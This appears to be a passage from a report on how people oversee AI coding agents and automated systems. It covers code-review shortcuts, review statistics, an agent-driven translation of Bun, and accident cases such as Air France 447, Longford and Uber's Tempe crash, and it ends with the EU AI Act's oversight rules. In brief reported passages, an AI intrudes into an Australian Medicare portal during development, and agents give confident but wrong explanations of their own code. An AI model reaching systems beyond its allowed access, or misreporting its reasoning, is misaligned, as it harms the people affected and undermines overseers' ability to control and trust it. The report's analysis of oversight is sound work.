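The developers in the interviews also found it hard to tell an agent what they wanted. One imagined asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. An agent might write code for exactly that route, while a good programmer would also add a setting for the length of the stop. Experienced developers also consider security, speed and ease of maintenance without being asked, but an agent may overlook whatever the prompt leaves out. The interviewees could not always tell in advance how much detail an agent needed, and at some point explaining the task took more effort than the agent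 saved.

These developers often knew what they wanted but could not express all of it, whereas the university tutors had no agreed standard. In a survey about goal clarity, the developers might report no problem.

The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The researchers had tried to recruit more widely, but confidentiality agreements made developers elsewhere reluctant to talk. The other five developers described similar experiences.

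The finding about live monitoring may already be out of date. Dhanorkar and colleagues think developers could skip monitoring because they gave agents small, quick tasks. In early 2025, Anthropic's models could complete software tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, and a year later they could complete tasks that take 12 hours, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Live monitoring would matter more on longer tasks, but it would also take more of the engineer's day.

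### Four shortcuts in reviewing code

The interviewed developers talked most about reviewing finished code, which was hard partly because they had not written it. One spent a long time working out how to change a font size. The developers also had to review the code again after every correction, in case the agent had altered something else.

How carefully developers read the agent's code depended on what it was for. One developer approved every line when the code was part of a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions based on that developer's understanding of it. Another let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. The first developer evidently felt responsible for understanding the code as well as for making sure it worked.

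Most reviews fell somewhere between these extremes, and developers used four shortcuts to get through them.

Some developers assessed the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and the final result and did not care what happened in between. This approach fails when the agent departs from the plan, as another developer had seen. In that case, the agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part.

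Developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests only cover situations that someone thought to include. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner describes mistakes that agents made when they translated a large program into another programming language. One was a temporary value that reduced the number of filenames the program could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. The program passed its whole test suite, but some real projects exceeded the new limit. Tests are even less reliable if the agent also writes them, because it may misunderstand the requirement the same way in both the code and the tests. One interviewed developer thought people could stop reading the code if they took full responsibility for the tests, but they would then have to review the tests instead.

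The third shortcut was to skim the agent's changes and explanations. Skimming can catch an unnecessary function or a missing file, but not a fault in code that looks right. Most of the mistakes in Sumner's project came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, the new language removed an internal check from the version that users received, along with a step inside the check that the program needed. The agent's explanation may not help, since one interviewed developer estimated that agents were wrong about their reasons 10% of the time, and always sounded confident.

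Developers trusted the agent when they did not know the subject. One released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They had read every line and thought the code "looked legit", but admitted they could not judge Go code. Dhanorkar and colleagues see signs of automation bias in this. Another developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if the agents agreed. However, two agents trained on similar material could easily make the same mistake.

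The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, and each is reasonable when time is short. Together they give less protection than they seem to, because the agent being checked writes the plan, the explanation and often the tests.

In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 13 of the 21 users were concerned about subtle bugs that pass review, 12 were concerned about losing their own understanding of the code, and 10 mentioned security flaws. These are concerns rather than counts of faults, but the users were experienced, and 20 of the 21 had programmed for at least eight years.

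### More code and less human review

Estimates of how much code AI writes depend on what people count. A study in *Science* found that AI had written about 29% of Python functions from the United States on GitHub, Fortune (2026) reported in January. Microsoft's chief executive said in April 2025 that AI wrote about 30% of his company's code. Anthropic reports that its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. That figure comes from a company that sells the model, and counting lines gives extra weight to long-winded code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests across 224 organisations, but its method misses AI use that leaves no trace.

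*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of what happens to code review. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

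| Measure | Earlier level | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Pull requests with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests eventually merged | 91% | 85% |

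Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. AI tools probably caused only part of this rise. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output with its earlier level and with coworkers' output in the same month, they estimated a rise to 1.46 times.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month and approved roughly twice as many without a comment. The share of pull requests with no human review rose from 11% to 32%, which, with the growth in the total, meant roughly nine times as many went unreviewed.

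A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as the same author's other pull requests from the same month. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Reviewers therefore did not neglect AI-written code in particular, but apparently had less time for all code.

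Other evidence on how people review agents' code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed AI pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors it calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that were active throughout. This group's rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools were in use, so agents cannot explain all of the difference. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests were merged faster than human ones on average, but those from four of the five agents studied drew more comments.

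The company's target gave engineers a precise number for how much to produce but didn't cover how they should oversee the work. He and colleagues recommend that companies also set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, and decide in advance which changes need no human approval. Without review targets, an engineer who spends an afternoon on one difficult review has little to show for it.

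### A million lines in eleven days

Sumner's project went much further. He co-founded Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs, and works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. In May 2026, he used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the Zig programming language into Rust. The work took 11 days, and about 64 agents ran at once at its peak. The final change added 1,009,272 lines.

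Suppose one person had tried to read those lines at 500 an hour. The speed is an assumption, and difficult code would take longer:

1,009,272 lines ÷ 500 lines per hour ≈ 2,019 hours

Reading a change of this size would take one person about 50 weeks of full-time work, or about 25 weeks at twice the speed. To finish in 11 days, 23 people would each have had to read for eight hours a day. Nobody can therefore assume that an engineer who approves such a change has read it.

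At the same speed, reading the median pull request at the company that He and colleagues studied would take about seven minutes, and reading 44 of them a month would take between five and six hours. A few very large changes would add a lot to that, and understanding code takes longer than reading it. But managers can still choose line-by-line review for much everyday work.

Sumner put most of his effort into the process that produced the code. He spent about three hours settling rules for the translation with Claude, read them over himself, and tried them on three of the 1,448 files. Two AI reviewers then checked each agent's work. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and had instructions to find faults. Sumner also read some of the output. When he found a problem, he changed the agents' instructions rather than repairing the code by hand. After every test passed on all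 six types of computer, he checked that the tests had really run, tried some commands and merged the change.

Baum and Laux would call much of this anticipatory oversight. Sumner had a great deal of control over how the agents worked, but could hardly have known what most individual lines of code did. He still made the final decision to merge.

Liu (2026), a critic of the project, objected two days after the merge that no human had read all the new code. He argued that tests check known behaviour and can miss badly handled errors or faults that appear only under heavy use. The filename limit supports his point. By July, Sumner had counted 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and no longer did) and reported that all were fixed. The same month, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, evidence that the new version of Bun was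 already in wide use.

Nineteen known faults in a million lines is an impressive result, but Bun's agents had a working program to copy and a test suite that made more than a million checks on some computers, and few projects have both. An engineer who asks for a new feature has no earlier version to compare it with. Other large translations seem to be following. Anthropic says that individual developers there moved ten packages of tens to hundreds of thousands of lines to new languages in one month.

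### Who has to sign off

Large companies are still working out who should approve AI-written changes. In March 2026, Amazon called engineers to a meeting about a series of outages. A briefing note seen by the Financial Times and quoted in Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the features of recent incidents and mentioned new uses of AI for which safeguards were "not yet fully established". According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes.

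Amazon disputes this. It told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers do not need senior approval for such changes, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* adds that Amazon traced the AI-related incident to an engineer's action. The public evidence consists of press accounts of internal documents and Amazon's denial, which is too little to establish what its engineers have to do.

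The reported rule would have had an advantage, because senior engineers are more likely to know when a plausible change will break something else, and they have the authority to refuse it. But they would also have become the bottleneck. If each had to approve the output of several colleagues using agents, they would probably take the same shortcuts as the developers in the interviews, and would be accountable for more code than they could check.

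*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in some open-source projects, contributors with little ownership of the code got changes they made with AI approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did. The reverse was true of changes made without AI. Most of the AI-assisted changes were closed without any explicit review. If companies have similar habits, requiring a signature would at least make someone look at each change, though not necessarily carefully.

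Late in the period studied by He and colleagues, the company began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, so some changes had no human approver. The engineer who submitted such a change might reasonably think the company had accepted the risk, while the company might think the engineer had. A written policy should state in advance who accepts the risk.

It should also cover the engineer on call, who has to respond when the software fails. Suppose an agent's change brings down the product overnight, and the engineer on call neither requested nor approved it. If a colleague had written the code by hand, she could wake him and ask how it works. A colleague who had only glanced at the agent's summary might know little more than she does. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks, "and I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". A sensible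 rule would require whoever approves a change to be able to explain it and to be available when it fails, but that would limit how many changes one person can approve.

### What flat revert rates can show

Human review became thinner at the company with the doubling target, but the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier pull request and is a common sign that software has got worse. Developers also did not open a disproportionate number of bug fixes in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change. The share of pull requests that were merged fell a little, but He and colleagues describe it as essentially flat.

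Oversight may still have been adequate. Perhaps many of the lost human comments concerned style, and AI reviewers caught the faults that mattered. This is plausible because Anthropic estimates, from a test on its own past incidents, that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before release, and human reviewers had missed those bugs. The company's data also cover ten months after the target, long enough for many serious faults to come to light.

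However, a revert depends on someone noticing a fault and deciding to undo the change. If a change makes the software slightly slower or duplicates existing code, people may never trace the problem back to it. Once other engineers have built on the change, repairing it is often easier than removing it. The check on later bug fixes would also miss a fault that took a month to appear or that a different developer repaired.

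A lower share of reverts can look like an improvement even when the number of reverts has risen. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, while all pull requests grew 1.8 times. Bug fixes grew faster still, at 2.6 times. These could be repairs to old faults that nobody had had time to fix, or to faults that agents had just introduced. The researchers could not tell which, and they had no data on outages or on how easy the code was to maintain.

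Research on damage that takes longer to appear is also inconclusive. He et al. cite studies that link AI tools to more complex code and weaker understanding among developers, but also a controlled experiment in which developers who later worked on AI-assisted code found it no harder to change. Engineers could also lose skill even if the software stays sound, as some dosimetrists said they had with RadPlan.

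The flat rates are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the researchers claim no more than that. The rates are much weaker evidence about the engineers' oversight. If tests and AI reviewers caught most of the faults, reverts would have stayed flat even if human reviewers had contributed almost nothing. In that case, the engineers would be accountable for working software that they had little effect on.

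A company could measure what its reviewers contribute by adding known faults to a sample of pull requests, keeping those changes out of the product, and counting how many faults the reviewers find that the automated checks missed. It could also ask engineers to explain changes they approved a month earlier, or to repair one without an agent. If they couldn't, the company would know before an outage that their understanding was slipping.

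## Accident and incident reports: who was blamed and who had control

Software engineers can approve an agent's changes for years without anyone asking how well they understood them, but after a fatal accident, investigators reconstruct what the person in charge could see and how long they had to act. A court may then decide separately who is responsible. The *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, states at the outset that the investigation does not aim to apportion blame or liability.

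### Four minutes over the Atlantic

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, crashed while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. The captain had left the cockpit to rest, leaving two co-pilots. The one at the controls had 2,936 hours of flying experience and the other had 6,547. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected and the flight computers switched to a mode without the usual protection against stalling. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle to keep the aircraft up, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

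| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened | What the pilots could see or hear |
|---|---|---|
| First seconds | The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose | Speed readings fell sharply; the stall warning sounded briefly twice |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said they had lost the speeds | Messages listed failed systems but gave no procedure to follow |
| 46 seconds | The co-pilot at the controls selected full thrust and raised the nose again | A voice repeated "stall", without a visual display to confirm it |
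| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned; the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The stall warning stopped |
| About 2 minutes 12 seconds | The co-pilot lowered the nose | The stall warning started again |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea | Ground-proximity warnings had sounded for 11 seconds |

The stall warning depended on the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air, which no instrument showed the pilots. The computers rejected that measurement whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. The warning therefore stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, and started again when the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose.

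Neither co-pilot mentioned the stall warning during the 54 seconds that it sounded continuously. The BEA suggests several possible reasons. An altitude alarm had already been sounding for most of the time since the autopilot disconnected, and the first brief stall warnings could have seemed false. The flight director, which shows pilots how to steer, at times displayed guidance to raise the nose. The co-pilot at the controls may also have thought the aircraft was flying too fast, because he had learned in training to associate the shaking he felt with excessive speed as well as with a stall.

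The cockpit recording is rare evidence of how much control an operator felt he had. About a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the co-pilot at the controls said that he didn't have control of the plane at all, but the engines and control surfaces were responding to his inputs. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, he had causal power but not enough knowledge to use it. Ueda and colleagues cite the crash as an example of how hard it is to retake control when automation fails.

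He also had very little time. Experts told the French courts that the crew could still have recovered the aircraft at 35,000 feet, roughly its altitude when the captain returned. Johnsen and Park regard two minutes as an exceptional minimum for a decision under such pressure. By their account, the pilots of US Airways Flight 1549 took that long to decide what to do after birds disabled both engines, before landing on the Hudson River. The Air France crew had about 97 seconds and did not know what was wrong.

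Airbus and Air France had decided much earlier what the crew would know. Airbus designed the displays and the stall warning. Air France trained the co-pilots but did not teach them to fly by hand at high altitude or to recover from a stall there. Both companies knew that ice could block the probes and had agreed to replace them. Air France began replacing them two days before the crash.

### From acquittal to conviction

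French judges disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were criminally responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. Investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, but an appeal court sent it to trial, and a lower court acquitted both companies in April 2023. Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports that the lower court found imprudence but no indisputable causal link with the accident. On 21 May 2026, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026) convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and fined each €225,000, the maximum. Republic World's *Paris Appeals Court Finds Airbus, Air France Guilty of Corporate Manslaughter* explains that the appeal court had reviewed the evidence from scratch in a new trial.

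In the Cour d'appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026), the court listed four faults by Airbus:

- It did not provide a message explaining the cause of the failure within the first few seconds.
- It had not introduced a stall-recovery procedure before the accident.
- It rated the loss of speed readings as "major" when a rating of "hazardous" would have allowed the authorities to ground the aircraft.
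- It was slow to tell airlines what it knew.

Air France's faults were inadequate training and a failure to learn from crews who had reported similar incidents in 2008 and 2009. The court found that each fault had certainly contributed to the deaths, though indirectly. It rejected Airbus's argument that only the pilots' mistakes had caused the crash.

The BEA found that the severity rating rested on assumptions about how pilots would behave, and that these had proved wrong in this accident. Airbus and the regulators had treated the failure as manageable because they expected a crew to control the flight path, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. A company that approves an AI tool because it expects an overseer to catch the tool's mistakes is making the same kind of assumption, and should test that assumption before relying on it.

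The court's reasoning about the fault message is easier to accept than its reasoning about the recovery procedure. A message naming the fault would have answered the question the co-pilots were asking. But they never realised they were stalling, so a recovery procedure would have helped only if training or a better display had also enabled them to recognise the stall.

The court went further than the investigators in clearing the crew. AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026) reports that the court held the companies "solely and entirely responsible". It did not rule out pilot errors, but the presiding judge said that "nothing can be held against" the pilots. The French pilots' union, SNPL, welcomed the convictions in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026). Airbus announced an appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases, in *AF447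 Flight* (2026), and Air France said it would appeal too. The Court of Cassation considers points of law, so it may overturn the convictions without re-examining what happened in the cockpit.

### The engineers who had moved away

On 25 September 1998, pumps that circulated warm oil stopped at the Longford gas plant in Victoria, Australia. Without the oil, a heat exchanger became so cold that its steel turned brittle. Operators had about four hours to act before workers restarted the flow. The exchanger then cracked and the escaping gas caught fire, killing two people and injuring eight.

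The operators could see alarms and unusually cold equipment, but they were used to running the plant with alarms sounding. According to the royal commission that investigated, neither they nor their supervisors understood the danger of sending warm oil into the cold exchanger. The operators could have left the flow off, but nobody had taught them why they should.

Esso, which ran the plant, had moved its engineers to Melbourne, about 200 kilometres away, in 1992. The commission thought this had deprived operators of knowledge they used to gain by working alongside engineers. People on site could still have telephoned for advice, but only if they had realised they needed it. Esso had also planned a detailed hazard study of that part of the plant but never carried it out.

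Esso told the commission that its operators had received suitable training and failed to apply it. The commission rejected this and blamed Esso for the gaps in the operators' knowledge. In 2001, the Supreme Court of Victoria fined Esso A$2 million for breaches of workplace safety law.

Nobody can show that an engineer on site would have prevented the explosion, and the commission gave more weight to inadequate training. But the case shows how operators may become less able to recognise an emergency when engineers leave, even if they gain more say over their work and report more job control. The restructuring surveys could easily miss this loss. The polymer plant's managers could make the same mistake if they decided that the recommendation tool made an on-site process engineer unnecessary.

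### A safety driver and her employer

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded the record of her movement, so it couldn't predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Vasquez therefore heard an alert with 0.2 seconds left.

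That alert was useless to her, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably still have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. She had spent most of the last six seconds looking down, and the NTSB named her inattention, caused by her mobile phone, as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risk inadequately, supervising its drivers poorly and failing to guard against complacency, the tendency to stop watching automation that usually works.

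Uber could have reduced the danger without needing anyone to react quickly. It disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. A few months before the crash, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It also had video of its drivers at work but seldom checked it.

In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, which had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. Vasquez was at fault, but the difference in control between her and Uber does not explain why only she was prosecuted.

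### When blame falls on the nearest person

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that an operator can similarly protect a technology by absorbing the blame for a failure they had limited control over. The nearest person then appears to be at fault instead of the technology. Elish considers this more than ordinary scapegoating because the system's workings and the rules around it help direct blame to the operator. For example, regulators certify an autopilot on the assumption that a pilot will take over when it disconnects, so if it disconnects as designed and the pilot can't cope, the failure is officially the pilot's alone.

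Her clearest example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because misleading instrument readings led them to think the system contained too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, and managers had ignored recurring trouble with a clogged filter. The presidential commission recognised these wider problems but wrote that the accident would have been minor without "human failures".

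Elish contrasts this with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could learn of a malfunction only from patients who felt pain. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects blame on operators to be greatest soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has had time to examine the system.

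The three accidents support her idea only in part. The timing in Tempe fits it, as the local police chief suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Tempe is also the only one of the three in which the operator was convicted and the company was not. But Vasquez could have looked up and braked, so she had more control than the Air France pilots or the Longford operators, and she could be partly to blame while also taking blame that belonged to others.

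Esso blamed its operators for the Longford accident, but the commission and the court held the company responsible. An independent inquiry with access to training records can evidently reverse the pattern of blaming operators.

The Air France case is harder to classify. The American news coverage that Elish criticises dates from 2012, after the BEA had finished its three-year investigation, so haste cannot explain why the coverage focused on the pilots. It may instead reflect how the BEA presented its findings. Five of the six events in the BEA's summary of the accident concern what the crew did or failed to do. The BEA lists training, displays and the failure to learn from earlier incidents afterwards, as factors that explain those events. A journalist who quoted only the list of events would be accurate but would still mislead readers.

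The pilots died in the crash, so no prosecutor had to decide whether to charge them. The French convictions therefore do not show that the pilots would have escaped prosecution.

Elish studied American perceptions of blame rather than legal liability, using selected accidents and headlines. She shows that the pattern occurs, but not how common it is. The experiments described earlier, in which observers held overseers more responsible than their influence justified, are better evidence of a general tendency. Accident reports also show that a company may encourage this tendency when it has something to lose.

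### AI developers' incidents in 2026

When an AI system causes harm during development, the person most closely involved may be an engineer who set up a test, or one who was supposed to read its logs. There may be no pilot or driver at the scene.

OpenAI learned in August 2026 that in June its AI had intruded into a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company told the Australian government on 10 September and later called its own response "not good enough".

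Responsibility for the delay differs before and after OpenAI learned of the intrusion. Between June and August, an engineer could have reported the intrusion only if the company's monitoring had revealed it. If it had not, the people who decided what to monitor and how quickly to review the results had more control than whoever was on duty. Once OpenAI knew, it took between 10 and 40 days to inform the government, depending on when in August it found out. An engineer can raise an alarm inside a company, but senior managers usually decide when to notify a foreign government.

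The delay resembles one of the faults the French court found in Airbus, which knew about a danger and was slow to warn the people who could prepare for it. The consequences were very different, but in both cases people outside the company depended on it for information. OpenAI admitted that it responded badly, but the admission does not show which decision caused the delay or who made it.

Meta attributed an incident in one of its tests to a partner's misconfiguration. This may be accurate, but it explains as little as "pilot error" does. Whoever entered the wrong setting was working within a test that somebody else had designed, and that design allowed a wrong setting to cause an incident. To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator would need to know who was supposed to check the configuration, whether Meta's engineers could see it, and who could have stopped the test. If only the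 partner could see and change the setting, most of the responsibility may belong to the partner. Meta's share would be larger if it had approved the arrangement without checking it.

Both explanations come from companies with a reputation to protect, as Esso's did. An admission of fault is more credible than an explanation that blames someone else, but neither replaces an independent investigation with access to logs, instructions and the people involved.

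### The failures that investigators study

Accident investigators start from a failure, which makes the cause hard to identify. The Air France crew did not apply the procedure for unreliable speed readings, but the BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also repeatedly failed to apply it and had survived. Skipping the procedure therefore cannot fully explain the crash. Without those flights for comparison, an investigator might have recommended stricter enforcement of the procedure and missed the more unusual mistake, the steep climb.

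Hindsight is a problem even for careful investigators. Anyone who knows that the aircraft was stalling will find the repeated word "stall" hard to miss. The co-pilots heard it among other alarms, without knowing which of their instruments to believe. The BEA tried to reconstruct what they saw, but the flight recorder had not stored the speeds displayed to the co-pilot at the controls, who was sitting on the right. It had stored only those on the left-hand display and the standby instrument. This gap is one reason the BEA recommended cameras that film the instrument panel.

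Counts of accident causes also depend partly on how far investigators looked. Johnsen and Park cite estimates that poor design causes 40% to 50% of accidents, but note that the quality of investigations varies widely and that many end once investigators find a human error. Johnsen and Park also found no scientific basis for the common claim that human error causes 80% of shipping accidents.

Accident reports also contain little information about how often overseers prevent harm. The Hudson River landing was fully investigated because the aircraft still ended up in the water. If the plant operator rejects a bad recommendation and the batch turns out well, nobody will investigate, and her employer may conclude that her supervision was never needed. A routine record of the errors overseers catch, like the one the radiation clinicians shared, would show how often they prevent harm.

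## Law and industry guidance on the supervisor's role

Laws and industry guidance set in advance some of the expectations that courts and inquiries apply when they judge, after an accident, whether a company prepared its operators well enough. *Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026) calls the European Union's AI Act the first comprehensive and binding framework for AI. The Act puts most of its duties on providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The plant operator's employer would be a deployer. The Act uses "operator" to mean providers, deployers and others in the supply chain, not the person at the control panel (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

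### What the system must let an overseer do

The Act's oversight rules apply to "high-risk" AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider can build the necessary measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to take. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

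- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

This list covers two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, knowledge and the power to intervene. It includes little on self-control beyond the item on automation bias. It also sets no minimum time for a decision, so the plant operator could have every ability on the list but be unable to use it within ninety seconds.

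Awareness of automation bias may not change what overseers do. Warnings had mixed results in the experiments described earlier, so a provider should test whether its own warning works before relying on it.

Arranging a safe halt in a chemical plant also takes more than a stop button. During the start-up of a polymer process, the correct settings keep changing, so freezing them when the operator stops the tool could spoil the batch or cause greater harm. The tool's provider and the company running the plant would have to decide in advance what should happen after the tool stops.

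Article 14 sets a stricter rule for AI that identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm an identification before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for some police and border uses. Separate confirmation is a sensible precaution against diffusion of responsibility.

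### What the employer must provide

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The article does not define "support", which could include enough time, a second operator or an engineer to call.

Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff use it as instructed, they must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. At a plant, the operator would often be the first to notice such a risk, so her employer would need to give her a way to report it and make sure someone could act on the report, even at night.

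Article 26 explicitly leaves employers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. The employer therefore still makes most of the job-design choices that Parker and Grote consider decisive, such as how many systems one person watches or whether she keeps some manual work. Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives, but the article does not require it to consult them about the design. National laws and collective agreements can give workers stronger rights.

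Neither article specifies who is responsible for an error that an overseer misses. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) interprets Article 14 as requiring that ultimate responsibility remain with human operators, but the text of Article 14 only lists what overseers must be able to do. An employer would be wrong to tell the plant operator that the AI Act makes her responsible for every setting.

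European aviation law deals with individual accountability more directly. Johnsen and Park quote its definition of a "just culture", in which front-line staff are not punished for actions or decisions that match their experience and training, though gross negligence and wilful violations remain unacceptable. A similar principle for AI oversight would give some protection to an operator who accepted a recommendation that nobody with her training could have recognised as bad, but would not excuse an operator who had stopped looking at the screen.

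### When the duties start

The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring
- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, or are themselves such a product.

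The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private company could therefore buy a high-risk system in 2027 and use it for years without having to comply with either article. Frequent updates might end the exemption, depending on what counts as a significant change.

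The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and told the European Commission to write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 14, but need not reflect Article 26. The AI rules for machinery may therefore require manufacturers to build AI-controlled machines that people can oversee, without requiring factories to assign a trained person with enough authority to oversee them. Other workplace safety laws would still apply.

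### Whether the plant operator's tool is covered

These duties may not apply to the plant operator's recommendation tool. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) lists safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic management and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, among the high-risk uses. A polymer plant is not obviously critical infrastructure. The tool could also be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product, but its purpose is to balance energy use against quality. According to the Omnibus's explanatory text, a system intended solely to optimise performance does not have a safety function.

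However, the legal definition also covers a component whose failure endangers people or property. If a bad setting could overheat a reactor, the tool might meet that definition, although it would still have to be part of a regulated product or serve a listed use. The plant's lawyers would need to examine the harm the tool could cause if it fails, as well as its advertised functions.

The Dutch grid operators' tool comes closer to being covered by the rules, because electricity supply is on the list. But according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft guidelines exclude critical-infrastructure systems that only inform or optimise. An advisory tool might therefore fall outside the rules even if operators came to follow nearly all its advice. The exclusion depends on what the provider intends the system to do, whereas the experiments and the hospital study suggest that overseers'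 control also depends on how they use it.

Skadden also reports that the employment category covers performance evaluations. If the plant manager bought an AI system to rate operators by how often they accepted recommendations, that system could be high-risk even if the tool that recommends reactor settings was not. A coding agent for ordinary business software is probably not high-risk, but software an engineer builds with it, such as a hiring system, could be.

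A weaker rule on AI literacy applies to AI systems generally, so it covers both the plant operator and the software engineer. It originally required employers to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, employers only have to take measures to help staff develop it, and need not guarantee any particular level. Authorities began enforcing the rule in August 2026. A general course on AI could satisfy it without teaching the operator how her own tool goes wrong.

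### Why compliance is hard to test

Even where Articles 14 and 26 apply, an inspector will struggle to establish whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches. One is a checklist, which an auditor could use to check whether the overseer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. This is cheap, but an overseer could meet every item and still miss most errors. A checklist also might not distinguish a useful override from the pseudo-choices in the drone experiment.

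The alternative is to watch overseers at work and count how many bad outputs they detect and correct. This tests what the law is meant to achieve, but it takes time and expertise. Suppose an inspector plants 20 bad recommendations among the plant operator's usual ones and she catches them all. If each was equally hard to spot and she judged each independently, her true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

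0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05

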